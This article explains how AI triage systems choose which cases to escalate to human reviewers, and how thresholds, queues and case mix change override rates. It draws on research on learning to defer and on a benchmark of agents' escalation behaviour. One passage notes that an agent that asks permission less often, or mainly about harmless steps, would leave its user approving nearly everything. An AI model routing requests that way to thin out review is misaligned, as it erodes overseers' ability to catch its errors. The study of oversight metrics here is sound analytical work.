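# AI triage for human review: how escalation thresholds and case routing change override rates

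## What AI triage is and what an override rate counts

AI triage divides decisions between an AI system and people. The AI system processes cases such as card payments, social media posts or insurance claims, and decides most of them alone. A triage system, which may be a separate program or part of the same one, determines whether to escalate each case, which means sending it to a human reviewer. An override is a reviewer's reversal of the AI's decision or recommendation, and the override rate is the share of decisions that reviewers override.

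Organisations track this rate partly because they can compute it from records they already keep, and partly because human oversight of AI is now a legal matter. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit-scoring software, to design them so that people can disregard or override the output. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper that models this duty, interprets the law as requiring only that a person be able to override, not that a person be present. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives override frequency as an example of an oversight performance indicator in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026).

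The same override rate can be read as a good or a bad sign. The EDPS treats a system that needs frequent human intervention as deficient and unfit for deployment, so by that standard a low rate is good. But reviewers who approve everything unread would also produce a rate near zero. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends that organisations check correction rates together with the reasons for rejections and the time spent on reviews, and adds that a high correction rate does not by itself amount to good oversight. Comparing rates from month to month assumes that reviewers keep seeing the same kinds of case, but the triage system determines which cases they see.

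### One case, from score to reviewer

For each case, the AI system produces a decision (allow, remove, pay) and a score for how risky the case looks or how confident the system is. A rule compares the score with an escalation threshold to determine whether the case goes to a person. If it doesn't, the AI's decision takes effect automatically. If it does, a reviewer opens the case, often with the AI's score or recommendation on the screen, and upholds or overrides the decision. Some systems have two thresholds and send reviewers only the cases that score between them, while the AI's decisions on the rest take effect automatically.

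Card payments follow this pattern closely. Stripe processes payments for online merchants, and its *Transaction risk prevention* documentation says each payment can receive a risk score from 0 to 99. By default, the software blocks payments that score 75 or more and allows those that score 65 to 74, which merchants on some plans can send to a review queue. Reviewers override the software when they click "Refund", which reverses the payment. Clicking "Approve" closes the review and leaves the payment as it was, according to Stripe's *Review payments*.

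With social media posts, the AI often acts first. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes software that may remove a post when it rates a violation as nearly certain and sends less certain cases to human reviewers. The order in which they review these cases depends on severity, virality and the likelihood of a violation. If the owner of a removed post appeals and a reviewer restores it, the reviewer has overridden the removal.

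The insurer Allianz routes claims the same way. Software extracts the invoice date and policy number from uploaded documents, AI models check them against the policy, and uncertain cases go to human experts, according to the company's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. In 2025, Allianz fully automated the processing of 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims. For spoiled-food claims in Australia, potential rejections go to claims handlers, so an override there means a handler pays a claim the AI would have refused.

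The word "override" therefore covers different events. A bank analyst who closes a fraud alert reverses a flag by deciding that the transaction needs no further action. A moderator who restores a post reverses an action that has already affected someone. Overrides in Stripe's review queue can be counted either way. A refund is the override if the AI's decision was to let the payment through, while "Approve" is the override if its decision was to flag the payment for review. A team that approves 90 of 100 queued payments and refunds the rest has an override rate of 10% on the first count and 90% on the second, so comparing two organisations' rates requires knowing what each treats as the AI's decision.

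Even a plain reversal does not always correct a mistake. Meta's *Restored content* gives the example of posts that the company removed because of a malicious link and restored once the link was harmless. A single appeal can also restore many copies of the same post, and some posts restored in one quarter were appealed in the quarter before, so dividing a quarter's restorations by its appeals does not give a true rate. Meta's *Appealed content* also says that the number of appeals is not an indicator of how accurate the company's decisions are.

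### The case for reviewing only some cases

Without triage, reviewers usually can't examine every case carefully. The EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload for each reviewer's shift, and with such a cap, the number of staff limits how many cases can be reviewed, however many come in. Spreading reviewers' time evenly across cases wastes much of it. Meta reports that its reviewers once spent the vast majority of their time on posts that users had reported, and too much of it on posts that were trivial or clearly within the rules. Review also delays the people whose cases are waiting, and Stripe warns merchants that it can hold up good customers' orders.

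Dividing cases between an algorithm and human experts can produce fewer errors than giving every case to either one. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, studied photographs of the retina that doctors use to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Doctors had an error rate of roughly 5.5%, and an algorithm that graded every image had a rate of 4%. When the algorithm graded some images and doctors graded the rest, the error rate fell to roughly 3.5%.

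The gain had two sources. First, the algorithm's error rate varied widely between images. It made no errors on about 40% of them and far more than usual on a small set, which could go to doctors. Second, automating the easy images freed doctors to spend more effort on the hard ones. Raghu and colleagues calculated what extra opinions on the hard images would add, using grades that several doctors had already given each image. They did not run a trial in a working clinic, so the result does not show how reviewers perform at the end of a long queue. It also depends on estimating, for each image, whether the algorithm and the doctors are likely to err. Still, it shows that sending fewer cases to people need not make decisions worse.

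A triage system that works well will fill the review queue with the AI's likely mistakes. Reviewers should then reverse a larger share of these cases than of a random sample, so the override rate in the queue will overstate how often the AI is wrong in general.

### Two rates, and the errors that neither counts

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions, and people review 100 of them and override, or reverse, 20. The override rate per reviewed case is 20 out of 100, or 20%. The override rate per decision, which also counts the decisions nobody reviewed, is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. An "override rate" reported without its denominator could be either one.

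The rate per decision equals the rate per reviewed case multiplied by the review share, which is the fraction of all cases that people review, here 10%. Review shares differ a good deal between organisations and over time. Stripe has found that larger companies review a smaller fraction of their transactions. At Meta, language models have replaced roughly half of all human moderation requests, and the company plans to raise that share above 90% for some types of content, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which relays Financial Times reporting.

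Suppose auditors then examine all 1,000 decisions and find 52 wrong ones, 25 among the reviewed cases and 27 among the other 900. Suppose also that each of the 20 overrides corrected a real error. The catch rate is the share of AI errors in reviewed cases that reviewers correct, here 20 out of 25, or 80%. An uncaught error is a wrong AI decision that stands, either because nobody reviewed it or because the reviewer missed it. Reviewers missed 5 of the 32 uncaught errors here, and nobody reviewed the other 27. The AI was wrong in 5.2% of all its decisions, which matches neither override rate. Without the audit, the organisation's records would contain only the 20 corrected errors.

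Reviewers sometimes also reverse a decision that was right. With that allowance, the rate in the queue breaks down as follows:

$$\text{override rate per reviewed case} = e \times c + w$$

Here $e$ is the share of reviewed cases in which the AI was wrong, $c$ is the catch rate, and $w$ is the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer reversed a correct decision. In the example, $0.25 \times 0.80 + 0$ gives 0.20.

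There is good reason not to assume that $c$ is close to 1. To catch an error, a reviewer has to identify that the system has behaved inadequately and then decide whether to override it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, groups both steps under error detection. A reviewer can fail at the first step through automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's output. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament ruptures from scans; automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The study shows trained people following wrong advice, though the percentage is a share of errors and not a catch rate. A reviewer can fail at the second step for reasons such as lacking the authority or the time. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*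 describes a small claim that went from filing to final human review in under five minutes, including the software's work. That may be enough time for a claim over spoiled food, but it would be worrying for a disputed injury.

The EDPS names both override frequency and error detection rate as indicators. A log is enough to count overrides, but measuring how many errors reviewers detect requires an independent way of knowing which decisions were wrong. The test of "meaningful" oversight that the EDPS (2025) had set a year earlier, which is whether human involvement improves the decisions, requires this too.

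### Who controls the routing

In the simplest arrangement, people write the rule, and managers change its threshold for business reasons. Stripe lets merchants adjust the score at which its software allows or blocks a payment. Banks did the same with credit scores long before current AI. The FDIC (2024), which insures US bank deposits, publishes a manual for examiners of credit card lending. The manual's scoring chapter, dated March 2007, describes a cut-off score below which a bank refuses credit, and "cut-off bands", ranges of scores in which an applicant gets additional human judgment. When a scoring model starts to perform worse, one of the most common and often easiest remedies is to move the cut-off to keep losses on target.

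A model can instead learn the rule from data. *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage* (2021) uses the term "triage policy" for whatever determines when the model decides and when the human does. Researchers also call this field "learning to defer". Some train a model that can choose "defer to a person" as an answer, while others train a separate classifier to make that choice. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) proves that, for a given model and a given level of automation, the best policy compares the model's error with the human's error on each case and applies a threshold to the difference. A hard case may therefore stay with the model if people do no better on it. Managers still choose how much to automate, but nobody writes down which cases go where, and retraining can change the mix of cases in the queue even if nobody changes a setting.

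Third, the AI system doing the work may decide when to ask. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs for a user, may request permission before deleting a file, or it may judge the step safe and continue. Raghu and colleagues remarked in 2019 that algorithms differ from earlier automation technology because they can help decide what to automate. In their scheme, though, a separate calculation used estimates of likely error to allocate the cases. An agent that decides when to ask doesn't need that separate step. If it asks less often, the review share falls, and if it asks mainly about harmless steps, its user will approve nearly everything.

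### What a falling rate leaves open

An override rate can fall because the AI has improved, because reviewers have stopped looking, or because different cases have reached them. Inattentive reviewers lower the catch rate, $c$. A better AI and an easier mix of cases both lower the AI's error rate on reviewed cases, $e$, so the override rate alone cannot distinguish these two causes. The override rate per decision also falls when reviewers see a smaller share of decisions, even if $c$ and $e$ stay the same.

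All of these changes can happen in one organisation at the same time. Meta (2026) announced in March that AI would take over more content enforcement while people kept a key role in the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals from users with disabled accounts, which changes the cases people see. The company also says that in its tests the newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans, while employees describe "skeleton teams" after layoffs that cut some groups by half or two-thirds, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), which relays reporting by The Guardian. If Meta's reviewers reversed a smaller share of AI decisions next year, better models or smaller teams could explain the drop, but so could the change in cases alone.

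## How systems decide which cases go to a person

One way to set an escalation threshold is to compare the cost of reviewing a case with the cost of leaving an error in place. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule of this kind for pattern recognition systems, which assign inputs such as images to classes but can reject an input instead of classifying it. If each rejection costs a fixed amount, the rule is to reject an input whenever the expected cost of classifying it is at least that high. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) derives the rule by minimising the cost of each input separately, which works as long as rejecting one input doesn't make it harder to deal with the others.

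With two classes, the rule rejects cases whose probabilities fall in a middle band. An example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets the penalty at 0.2 for a rejection and 1 for a wrong label. With those penalties, a content moderation system would remove posts with more than an 80% chance of breaking the rules, keep those with less than a 20% chance, and send the rest to people. The penalty for a rejection has to be below 0.5 here, as *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) points out, because guessing at random between two classes gives an average penalty of 0.5.

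### Weighing a review against an error

Chow's rule leaves out what happens to an input after the system rejects it. In AI triage a reviewer takes over, and reviewers miss some errors. Let $p$ be the chance that the AI's decision is wrong, $L$ the cost of an error, $c$ the cost of a review and $h$ the catch rate. (The earlier formula for the override rate used $c$ for the catch rate, but in this literature $c$ usually means a cost.) If nobody reviews the case, the expected cost is $pL$. If somebody does, it is $c + p(1-h)L$, which is the price of the review plus the errors that survive it. Review is the cheaper choice when

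$$p \times h \times L > c$$

Suppose a review costs \$5, an error costs \$200 and reviewers catch 80% of errors. A review then saves \$160 on average when the AI is wrong, so it is worth paying for if $p$, the probability that the AI is wrong, is above 5/160, or 3.125%. If a review costs \$20, the cut-off rises to 12.5%. The cost might go up because the organisation gives the work to specialists or starts to count the time customers spend waiting.

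How much the cost of a review changes the review share depends on how the AI's errors are spread across cases. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions, of which 8,000 have a 1% chance of being wrong, 1,500 have a 5% chance and 500 have a 20% chance. If each review costs \$5, people see the 2,000 riskier cases, a review share of 20%. If each costs \$20, they see only the riskiest 500, or 5%, even though the AI's decisions are the same.

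The cut-off also depends on the catch rate. If tired reviewers caught only 40% of errors, each review would save half as much, and the cut-off for a \$5 review would double to 6.25%. An organisation that followed the rule would therefore review fewer cases when its reviewers got worse, although it might do better to spend the money on improving the reviews. Reviewers can also reverse correct decisions. If they reversed 1% of them, and each mistake also cost \$200, the original cut-off would rise from 3.1% to about 4.3%.

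A single threshold on the AI's confidence treats all errors as if they cost about the same. If an error would cost \$2,000, a \$5 review is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 0.25%. A large claim may therefore need review when a small one with the same confidence score does not.

The rule does not need an exact probability, but the estimate must fall on the correct side of the cut-off. In the example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, the cut-off is 0.8, so it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when confidence scores are inexact estimates from data, which in practice they nearly always are. Suppose a system estimates a 2% chance of error for a group of cases but is wrong in 6% of them. With a cut-off of 3.125%, the whole group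 goes unreviewed. The system is poorly calibrated, meaning its stated confidence does not match how often it is right.

Low cut-offs make this hard to check. If the true error rate in a group is 3%, an audit of 1,000 cases would estimate it only to within about one percentage point. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes a partial remedy: setting a separate threshold for each class. On remote-sensing images, this gave a better trade-off between errors and rejections than a single threshold when the probability estimates contained errors.

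### Estimating whether the person would do better

The formula above uses one catch rate for every case, but people are better at some cases than at others. Learning to defer replaces that rate with an estimate for each case. Madras and colleagues presented the idea in 2018 as a way to make joint decisions by a model and a person fairer and more accurate. In 2020 Mozannar and Sontag framed it as training the model and the routing rule together, according to the literature review in Doku's *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026).

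Training starts with past cases for which there is both a correct answer and a record of what the person decided. From these, the system learns to estimate how much loss to expect on a new case if the AI decides it, and how much if the person does. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, set out the quantity to minimise, which in simplified notation is

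$$\text{average cost} = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-r)\,\ell_{\text{AI}} + r\,\ell_{\text{person}} + c\,r\big]$$

Here $\ell_{\text{AI}}$ and $\ell_{\text{person}}$ are the two losses, and $r$ is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if it stays with the AI. For a fixed model, the best rule is to escalate when the AI's expected loss exceeds the person's by at least $c$. The earlier cost rule is the special case where the AI's expected loss is $pL$ and the person's is $p(1-h)L$, so the difference is $phL$.

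A rule that escalates a case only when the expected savings exceed the cost of review can leave a hard case with the AI and escalate an easier one. Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of being wrong about a blurred document, and a reviewer has a 28% chance. If each error costs \$200, escalating saves \$4 on average, less than the \$5 cost of a review, so the case stays with the AI. On a clearer document, the AI has a 10% chance of being wrong and the reviewer 2%. Escalating saves \$16 on average, so the case goes to the reviewer. Raghu and colleagues made the same comparison in their retina study.

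Training the model and the routing rule together optimizes the AI's accuracy only on the cases it keeps, because the formula counts its loss only on those cases. This is harmless while people decide the rest. But if managers later cut the share of cases sent for review without retraining the model, the AI will take over cases on which it may be unusually weak.

Retraining a large model is expensive, so Soen and colleagues leave the model as it is and train only the routing rule. Their method gives each case one weight for how well the model handles similar cases and another for how well the expert does, then escalates the case if the ratio favours the expert. They report that the method is competitive with existing ones and more robust when they deliberately corrupted the data. Performance also held up when they changed the share of cases sent to the expert without retraining, so managers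 can adjust the review share with a single setting.

All of these methods depend on a good estimate of how people perform. An organisation that records human decisions only for the cases it escalates has no data on how people perform on the others, a gap that researchers call selective labels. Reviewers also change, so a rule trained on the decisions of experienced staff could send the wrong cases to newly hired ones.

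### When reviewers run out of time

Many teams have a fixed number of reviewers, whereas the discussion so far has treated each case separately and assumed that another reviewer is always available for \$5. A capacity rule accounts for this limit by ranking cases by score and sending the $k$ highest to reviewers, where $k$ is the number they can review in a shift. The threshold is the score of the last case sent.

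If the team in the earlier example can review only 500 of the 10,000 decisions a day, it reviews the 500 cases with a 20% chance of error. It leaves the 1,500 with a 5% chance, although reviewing one of those would save \$8 on average and cost \$5. If volume doubles with the same mix, there are 1,000 of the riskiest cases, and half of them also go unreviewed. If the company then hires enough people for 4,000 reviews a day, the threshold drops far enough to include all the 5% cases. Both changes alter which cases reviewers see, even though the chance that the AI is wrong about any given case stays the same.

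Ranking a whole day's cases also requires waiting until the end of the day, which is impractical if a harmful post is already online. Content platforms instead tend to use fixed thresholds on how harmful a post probably is, one for removing it and another for sending it to review. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) argue that a fixed threshold sends reviewers more than they can handle when many borderline posts arrive, so delays grow, and leaves them with spare time when few arrive, while the AI misjudges posts they could have checked. They cite Facebook's figures for spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about 4 million posts per reviewer each month.

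In their model, posts arrive over time and the AI sees only a post's type, meaning features such as the words it contains. Only a human review reveals how harmful the individual post is. The AI makes a provisional decision to keep or remove each post, decides whether to put it in the review queue, and picks which waiting post a reviewer should see next. Three kinds of loss result:

- **Classification loss** comes from not yet knowing whether a type of post is harmful on average. Reviews reduce it, because the AI learns from them.
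- **Non-review loss** comes from posts that differ from the average of their type. A harmless-looking type may include a few very harmful posts, and without review they stay up.
- **Delay loss** comes from the queue. Each post that joins it makes later posts wait longer.

Borderline posts are not always the best ones to review, as the non-review loss shows. Suppose each post has a harm score, which is negative if the post does more good than harm. In one type, half the posts score +1 and half score −1. The average is zero, so the type is as borderline as possible, but keeping every post causes a loss of only 0.5 per post. In another type, 90% of posts score −10 and 10% score +40. The average is −5, so the AI keeps them all, and the harmful tenth causes a loss of 4 per post. Reviewing a post of the second type is worth eight times as much, but a rule that selects averages near zero would choose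 the first.

Lykouris and Weng's rule takes the expected loss from not reviewing a post, multiplies it by how long the post will stay visible, and weights the result. It sends the post to a reviewer if this figure is larger than the number of similar posts already waiting. The same post may therefore go to a reviewer when the queue is short but not when it is long. For the version of the problem in which the AI still has to learn, they add a second queue for posts whose main value is what the AI would learn from the reviewer's answer. They limit this queue to one post at a time so that it can't use up the reviewers' time.

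They prove that under their rule, the extra loss relative to an ideal policy with the same reviewers grows no faster than the square root of the longest time a post can stay visible. Quadrupling that time therefore at most doubles the guaranteed limit on the loss. If the AI decides everything, or people review everything, the loss can grow in proportion to that time. The rule also did substantially better in simulations than rules that ignored the queue. The model assumes that reviewers always judge posts correctly, so it leaves out the catch rate.

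### A threshold that moves with the queue

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that can answer questions or pass them to a team of experts. They measure the model's confidence by asking it the same question several times and counting how many answers agree. They penalize the system for each wrong answer it gives, each question it passes on, and each round a question waits in the queue.

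Their optimal policy has the same form as the cost rule, but it replaces the fixed $c$ with the marginal cost of deferral, which is the cost of the expert's time plus the extra waiting that one more deferral will cause. This marginal cost grows with the backlog, and the threshold moves with it. When the queue is full, no more cases can go to the experts, however uncertain the model's prediction is.

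A longer queue can raise the chance of error at which deferring a question to an expert makes sense. In a small example, an expert's answer costs \$5, an error costs \$200, and each round of waiting costs \$1. Experts finish one question every two rounds on average. If the queue is empty when the last question of the day arrives, the question will wait about one round. Deferring it therefore costs \$6 and makes sense if the model's chance of error is above 3%. If seven questions are ahead of it, it will wait about 15 rounds, so deferring it costs \$20 and the cut-off rises to 10%. With a 6% chance of error, the question goes to an expert if the queue is empty but gets the model's answer if seven questions are ahead of it.

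In practice, nobody knows at first how often the model is right at each level of confidence. The only evidence comes from expert answers, which the queue delays. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm therefore uses the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence so far. When experts have answered few questions, that estimate is low, so more questions go to them and produce more evidence. An algorithm that used the plain average could treat the model as reliable too early at some confidence level, stop sending those questions to experts, and never get the answers that would correct the mistake.

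They tested the algorithm on made-up data and on mathematics and medical exam questions, using Qwen language models. In a run of 50,000 medical questions, they compared it with a similar algorithm that ignored the queue. Accounting for the queue brought no benefit when experts could answer every question before the next one arrived, but it was essential for keeping costs down when they were slower. As in Lykouris and Weng's model, the experts always give the correct answer. Real reviewers with a long queue might hurry and miss more, and under the cost rule a lower catch rate would raise the cut-off further.

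### When confidence is a usable guide

Most of these rules rely on the AI being more accurate when it is more confident. Doku shows that raising the confidence threshold improves the accuracy of the decisions left to the AI at every step if and only if there is no inversion. An inversion is a band of confidence in which the AI is right more often than it is across all the cases above that band.

Sending an AI's low-confidence cases to people can make the remaining decisions less accurate on average if the AI's confidence doesn't match its accuracy. Suppose an AI is right in 85% of its low-confidence cases, 70% of its medium-confidence cases and 90% of its high-confidence cases, with equal numbers in each group. It is right in about 82% of cases overall. If the low-confidence group goes to people, the AI is right in only 80% of the rest, and reviewers spend their time on cases that it mostly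 got right.

Doku found an inversion in advertising data, where the task was to predict which browsing sessions would lead to a purchase or a similar result. When the score used hand-set weights, 9.3% of low-scoring sessions led to such a result, compared with 6.9% of medium-scoring ones. A simple statistical model trained on the same features put the groups in the right order, so the inversion in that case came from the hand-weighted score.

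Other failures are harder to repair. Doku distinguishes structural uncertainty, where the system has too little data about a case, from contextual uncertainty, where something relevant has changed or is missing from the data. He tested both with a model that predicted users' ratings in MovieLens, a public set of film ratings. Confidence was measured by the number of earlier ratings for the user or the film, so it could stay high for a user with hundreds of old ratings even after their taste had changed. For users new to the system, dropping the least confident 25% of predictions cut the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points. For ratings from a later period, dropping the least confident 10% cut the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but dropping 25% raised it to 1.035.

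Resetting the thresholds on recent data did not help, because the ranking itself was wrong. Training five versions of the model and treating disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty worked better, reducing the error from 1.024 to 1.001 with only one small reversal. These differences are small, all the tests used stored data, and the evidence that confidence becomes unreliable when conditions change comes mainly from this one set of film ratings. That evidence still gives reason for caution in fields where people change their behaviour to get past the system, as fraudsters do.

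A good ranking may also leave few cases for the AI to decide. Doku had a model assign 10,000 hospital stays to care pathways, and its accuracy rose steadily from 23% in the lowest band of confidence to 94% in the highest. But only 3% of stays scored above 0.8, where the model was right 93% of the time. A hospital that wanted that accuracy would have to send the other 97% to people.

### The same accuracy with different amounts of review

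In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that neither an AI system's accuracy nor the number of cases it would escalate was enough to decide whether to deploy it. They gave 16 AI agents 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a percentage confidence, and verdicts with confidence below a threshold would go to a clinician. The team set each agent's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. To pass, an agent and its reviewers together had to be right at least 76% of the time, with enough statistical margin to rule out luck.

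| System | Right without review | Cases reviewed | Right with review (estimate) | Lower bound of the estimate | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 33.9% | 80.9% | 77.7% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 61.9% | 87.4% | 85.1% | Yes |
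| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with full review |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review because its confidence was worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong verdict, Sonnet 5's confidence was higher for the right one about 68% of the time, compared with about 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% by chance. Across all 16 systems, this ability to separate right from wrong verdicts had almost no correlation with accuracy.

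GLM-5.2 sent the smallest share of cases to review and was the only system to fail. It decided 89% of the cases itself, and its estimated success rate was so close to the target that the true rate could easily have been below it. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence values, and no threshold between them met the standard the team had set for the first half of the cases. It passed only because clinicians would review every case.

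Comparing systems at a single target can mislead. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to whether its answers were right, but Qwen needed nearly twice as much review. Its nearest available threshold went well past the target, so clinicians would have reviewed more cases than the target required. For this reason, Chatrath and colleagues recommend comparing systems across a range of targets.

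The figures with review also depend on an assumed clinician success rate of 90%, because no clinicians actually reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues note that the true rate could vary with the threshold, since a more selective system may send people harder cases. They also calculated the lowest clinician success rate at which each agent would still pass. This was 68% for Sonnet 5 and 89% for GPT-5.6-Luna, which referred 41.6% of its cases for review. If clinicians were right 88% of the time instead of 90%, GPT-5.6-Luna would fail with the same review share.

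## How a moved threshold changes the override rate

Moving an escalation threshold can halve or double the override rate even if the AI makes the same decisions and reviewers work just as carefully. In an invented example, an AI system makes 100,000 decisions, which fall into four confidence bands from A (highest) to D (lowest).

| Band | Decisions | Share wrong | Errors | Errors that reviewers would correct |
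|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60,000 | 0.5% | 300 | 240 |
| B | 25,000 | 2% | 500 | 400 |
| C | 10,000 | 8% | 800 | 640 |
| D | 5,000 | 30% | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| All | 100,000 | 3.1% | 3,100 | 2,480 |

The last column assumes, without measurement, that reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the cases they see and never reverse a correct decision. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) makes a similar assumption, also unmeasured, in a simulation of staff who double-check food benefits before a US state pays them. The staff correct 80% of the real errors that an AI flags, but succeed only half the time when they have to search part of a file without a flag.

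### Reviewing more cases or fewer

Suppose the organisation starts by escalating bands C and D. Reviewers see 15,000 cases, 2,300 of them wrong, and override 1,840 of those. That is 12.3% of reviewed cases and 1.84% of all decisions. Reviewers miss the other 460 errors, and 800 more are in bands A and B, which nobody reviews, so 1,260 errors go uncaught.

| Bands reviewed | Cases reviewed | Overrides | Override rate per reviewed case | Override rate per decision | Uncaught errors |
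|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 5,000 | 1,200 | 24.0% | 1.20% | 1,900 |
| C and D | 15,000 | 1,840 | 12.3% | 1.84% | 1,260 |
| B, C and D | 40,000 | 2,240 | 5.6% | 2.24% | 860 |
| All four | 100,000 | 2,480 | 2.5% | 2.48% | 620 |

If the organisation cuts review back to band D, the override rate per reviewed case almost doubles, while the rate per decision falls by about a third. A manager who saw only one of these rates might think the AI had got worse or improved, depending on which rate it was. If the organisation adds band B instead, reviewers correct 400 more errors but the rate per reviewed case drops by more than half, so a lower rate per reviewed case can accompany better oversight.

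The rate per reviewed case is an average over everything in the queue. Band B adds 25,000 reviews but only 400 overrides, or 1.6% of the new cases, so it lowers the average. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains that, for classifiers in general, the share of flagged cases that are true positives is the average risk of the cases beyond the threshold. The denominator of the rate per decision is always 100,000, so in this example extra reviews can only raise that rate. As long as the bands are in the right order, moving the threshold alone changes the two rates in opposite directions.

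The error rate among unreviewed decisions also depends on the threshold. Researchers call this rate selective risk, and *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes it as the risk of a "silent" failure in a prediction the system has accepted. When only band D is reviewed, the AI is wrong in 1.7% of unreviewed decisions and 30% of reviewed ones. Adding band C to the queue lowers these rates to 0.9% and 15.3%, because band C has a higher error rate than A and B but a lower one than D. The AI's error rate across all decisions stays at 3.1%.

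Moving the threshold changes the final outcomes because reviewers catch different errors, even though the AI's decisions and the reviewers' care stay the same. When the organisation stops reviewing band C, 640 people are left with wrong decisions that reviewers would have corrected.

Catching more errors may also not be worth the cost. At \$5 a review, adding band B costs \$125,000 and corrects 400 errors, or about \$313 per correction. If an error costs \$200, as in the earlier cost example, reviewing band B would cost more than it saves. The gain also depends on reviewers staying as careful with 40,000 cases as they were with 15,000, and real catch rates can change with the queue. If the catch rate fell below about 66%, reviewers would correct fewer errors in bands B, C and D together than they had in C and D alone.

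### The same number of reviews, spent on other cases

In the invented example, we can hold human effort fixed and change only which cases reviewers see, as in the retina study by Raghu and colleagues. Suppose reviewers still see 15,000 cases, but 10,000 come from band A and 5,000 from band C.

| Source of the 15,000 cases | Overrides | Override rate per reviewed case | Override rate per decision | Uncaught errors |
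|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of C and D | 1,840 | 12.3% | 1.84% | 1,260 |
| A random sample of all decisions | 372 | 2.5% | 0.37% | 2,728 |
| 10,000 from A and 5,000 from C | 360 | 2.4% | 0.36% | 2,740 |

This time both override rates fall, and uncaught errors more than double. The review share stays at 15%, so a manager who tracks the reviewers' workload would see nothing unusual. Choosing the cases for review at random would have worked slightly better.

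However, routing can be sound even when the override rate is low. An organisation might deliberately review confident decisions because mistakes in them would be very expensive. If the 10,000 cases from band A were its largest insurance claims, correcting 40 errors among them could be worth more than correcting hundreds of small ones.

Chohlas-Wood's simulation shows that a high override rate doesn't prove that the routing is good either. In SNAP, the US food assistance programme, states will have to pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or more. The simulated AI looks for mistakes in caseworkers' decisions, so reviewers are correcting people, not an AI. Chohlas-Wood assumes that 80% of the AI's flags point to real errors and that reviewers correct 80% of those, so about 64% of flags should lead to a correction in every state.

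Even so, of the 27 states and districts that started with error rates at or above the 6% limit, only 19 got below it after reviewers checked the flags. The simulated AI cannot flag income that an applicant never reported, because nothing in the file would reveal it. In Massachusetts, the error rate was still above 6% after reviewers had checked every flag. When Chohlas-Wood changed which errors the AI could detect, the number of jurisdictions that got below the limit ranged from 14 to 27, even though 64% of flags led to a correction each time. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they show that the share of flags leading to a correction is a poor guide to the errors that never reach a reviewer.

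### A fixed threshold and a different mix of cases

The override rate can also change when the threshold stays the same. Suppose the organisation still reviews bands C and D, but 10,000 additional band C cases replace 10,000 easy band A cases. Reviewers now see 25,000 cases and override 2,480. The override rate per reviewed case falls from 12.3% to 9.9%, although the AI's overall error rate rises from 3.1% to 3.85% because the cases are harder. Uncaught errors rise from 1,260 to 1,370.

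Economists and statisticians know this problem from tests for discrimination. One test compares how often police find contraband, such as drugs, when they search members of different groups. A lower success rate for one group suggests that police search its members on weaker evidence. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give an example in which this conclusion is wrong. Some white drivers have a 1% chance of carrying contraband and others have a 75% chance, while for black drivers the two figures are 1% and 50%. Police search anyone with a chance of at least 10%, whatever their race. Searches of white drivers then succeed 75% of the time and searches of black drivers 50% of the time, although the threshold is the same.

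The success rate of driver searches depends on how far above the search threshold the searched drivers are, a problem the literature calls infra-marginality. *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests* (2020) shows that two groups tested at the same risk threshold can likewise have different shares of positive results. Similarly, two teams that use the same escalation threshold can have different override rates because one handles harder cases.

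### When reviewers reverse correct decisions

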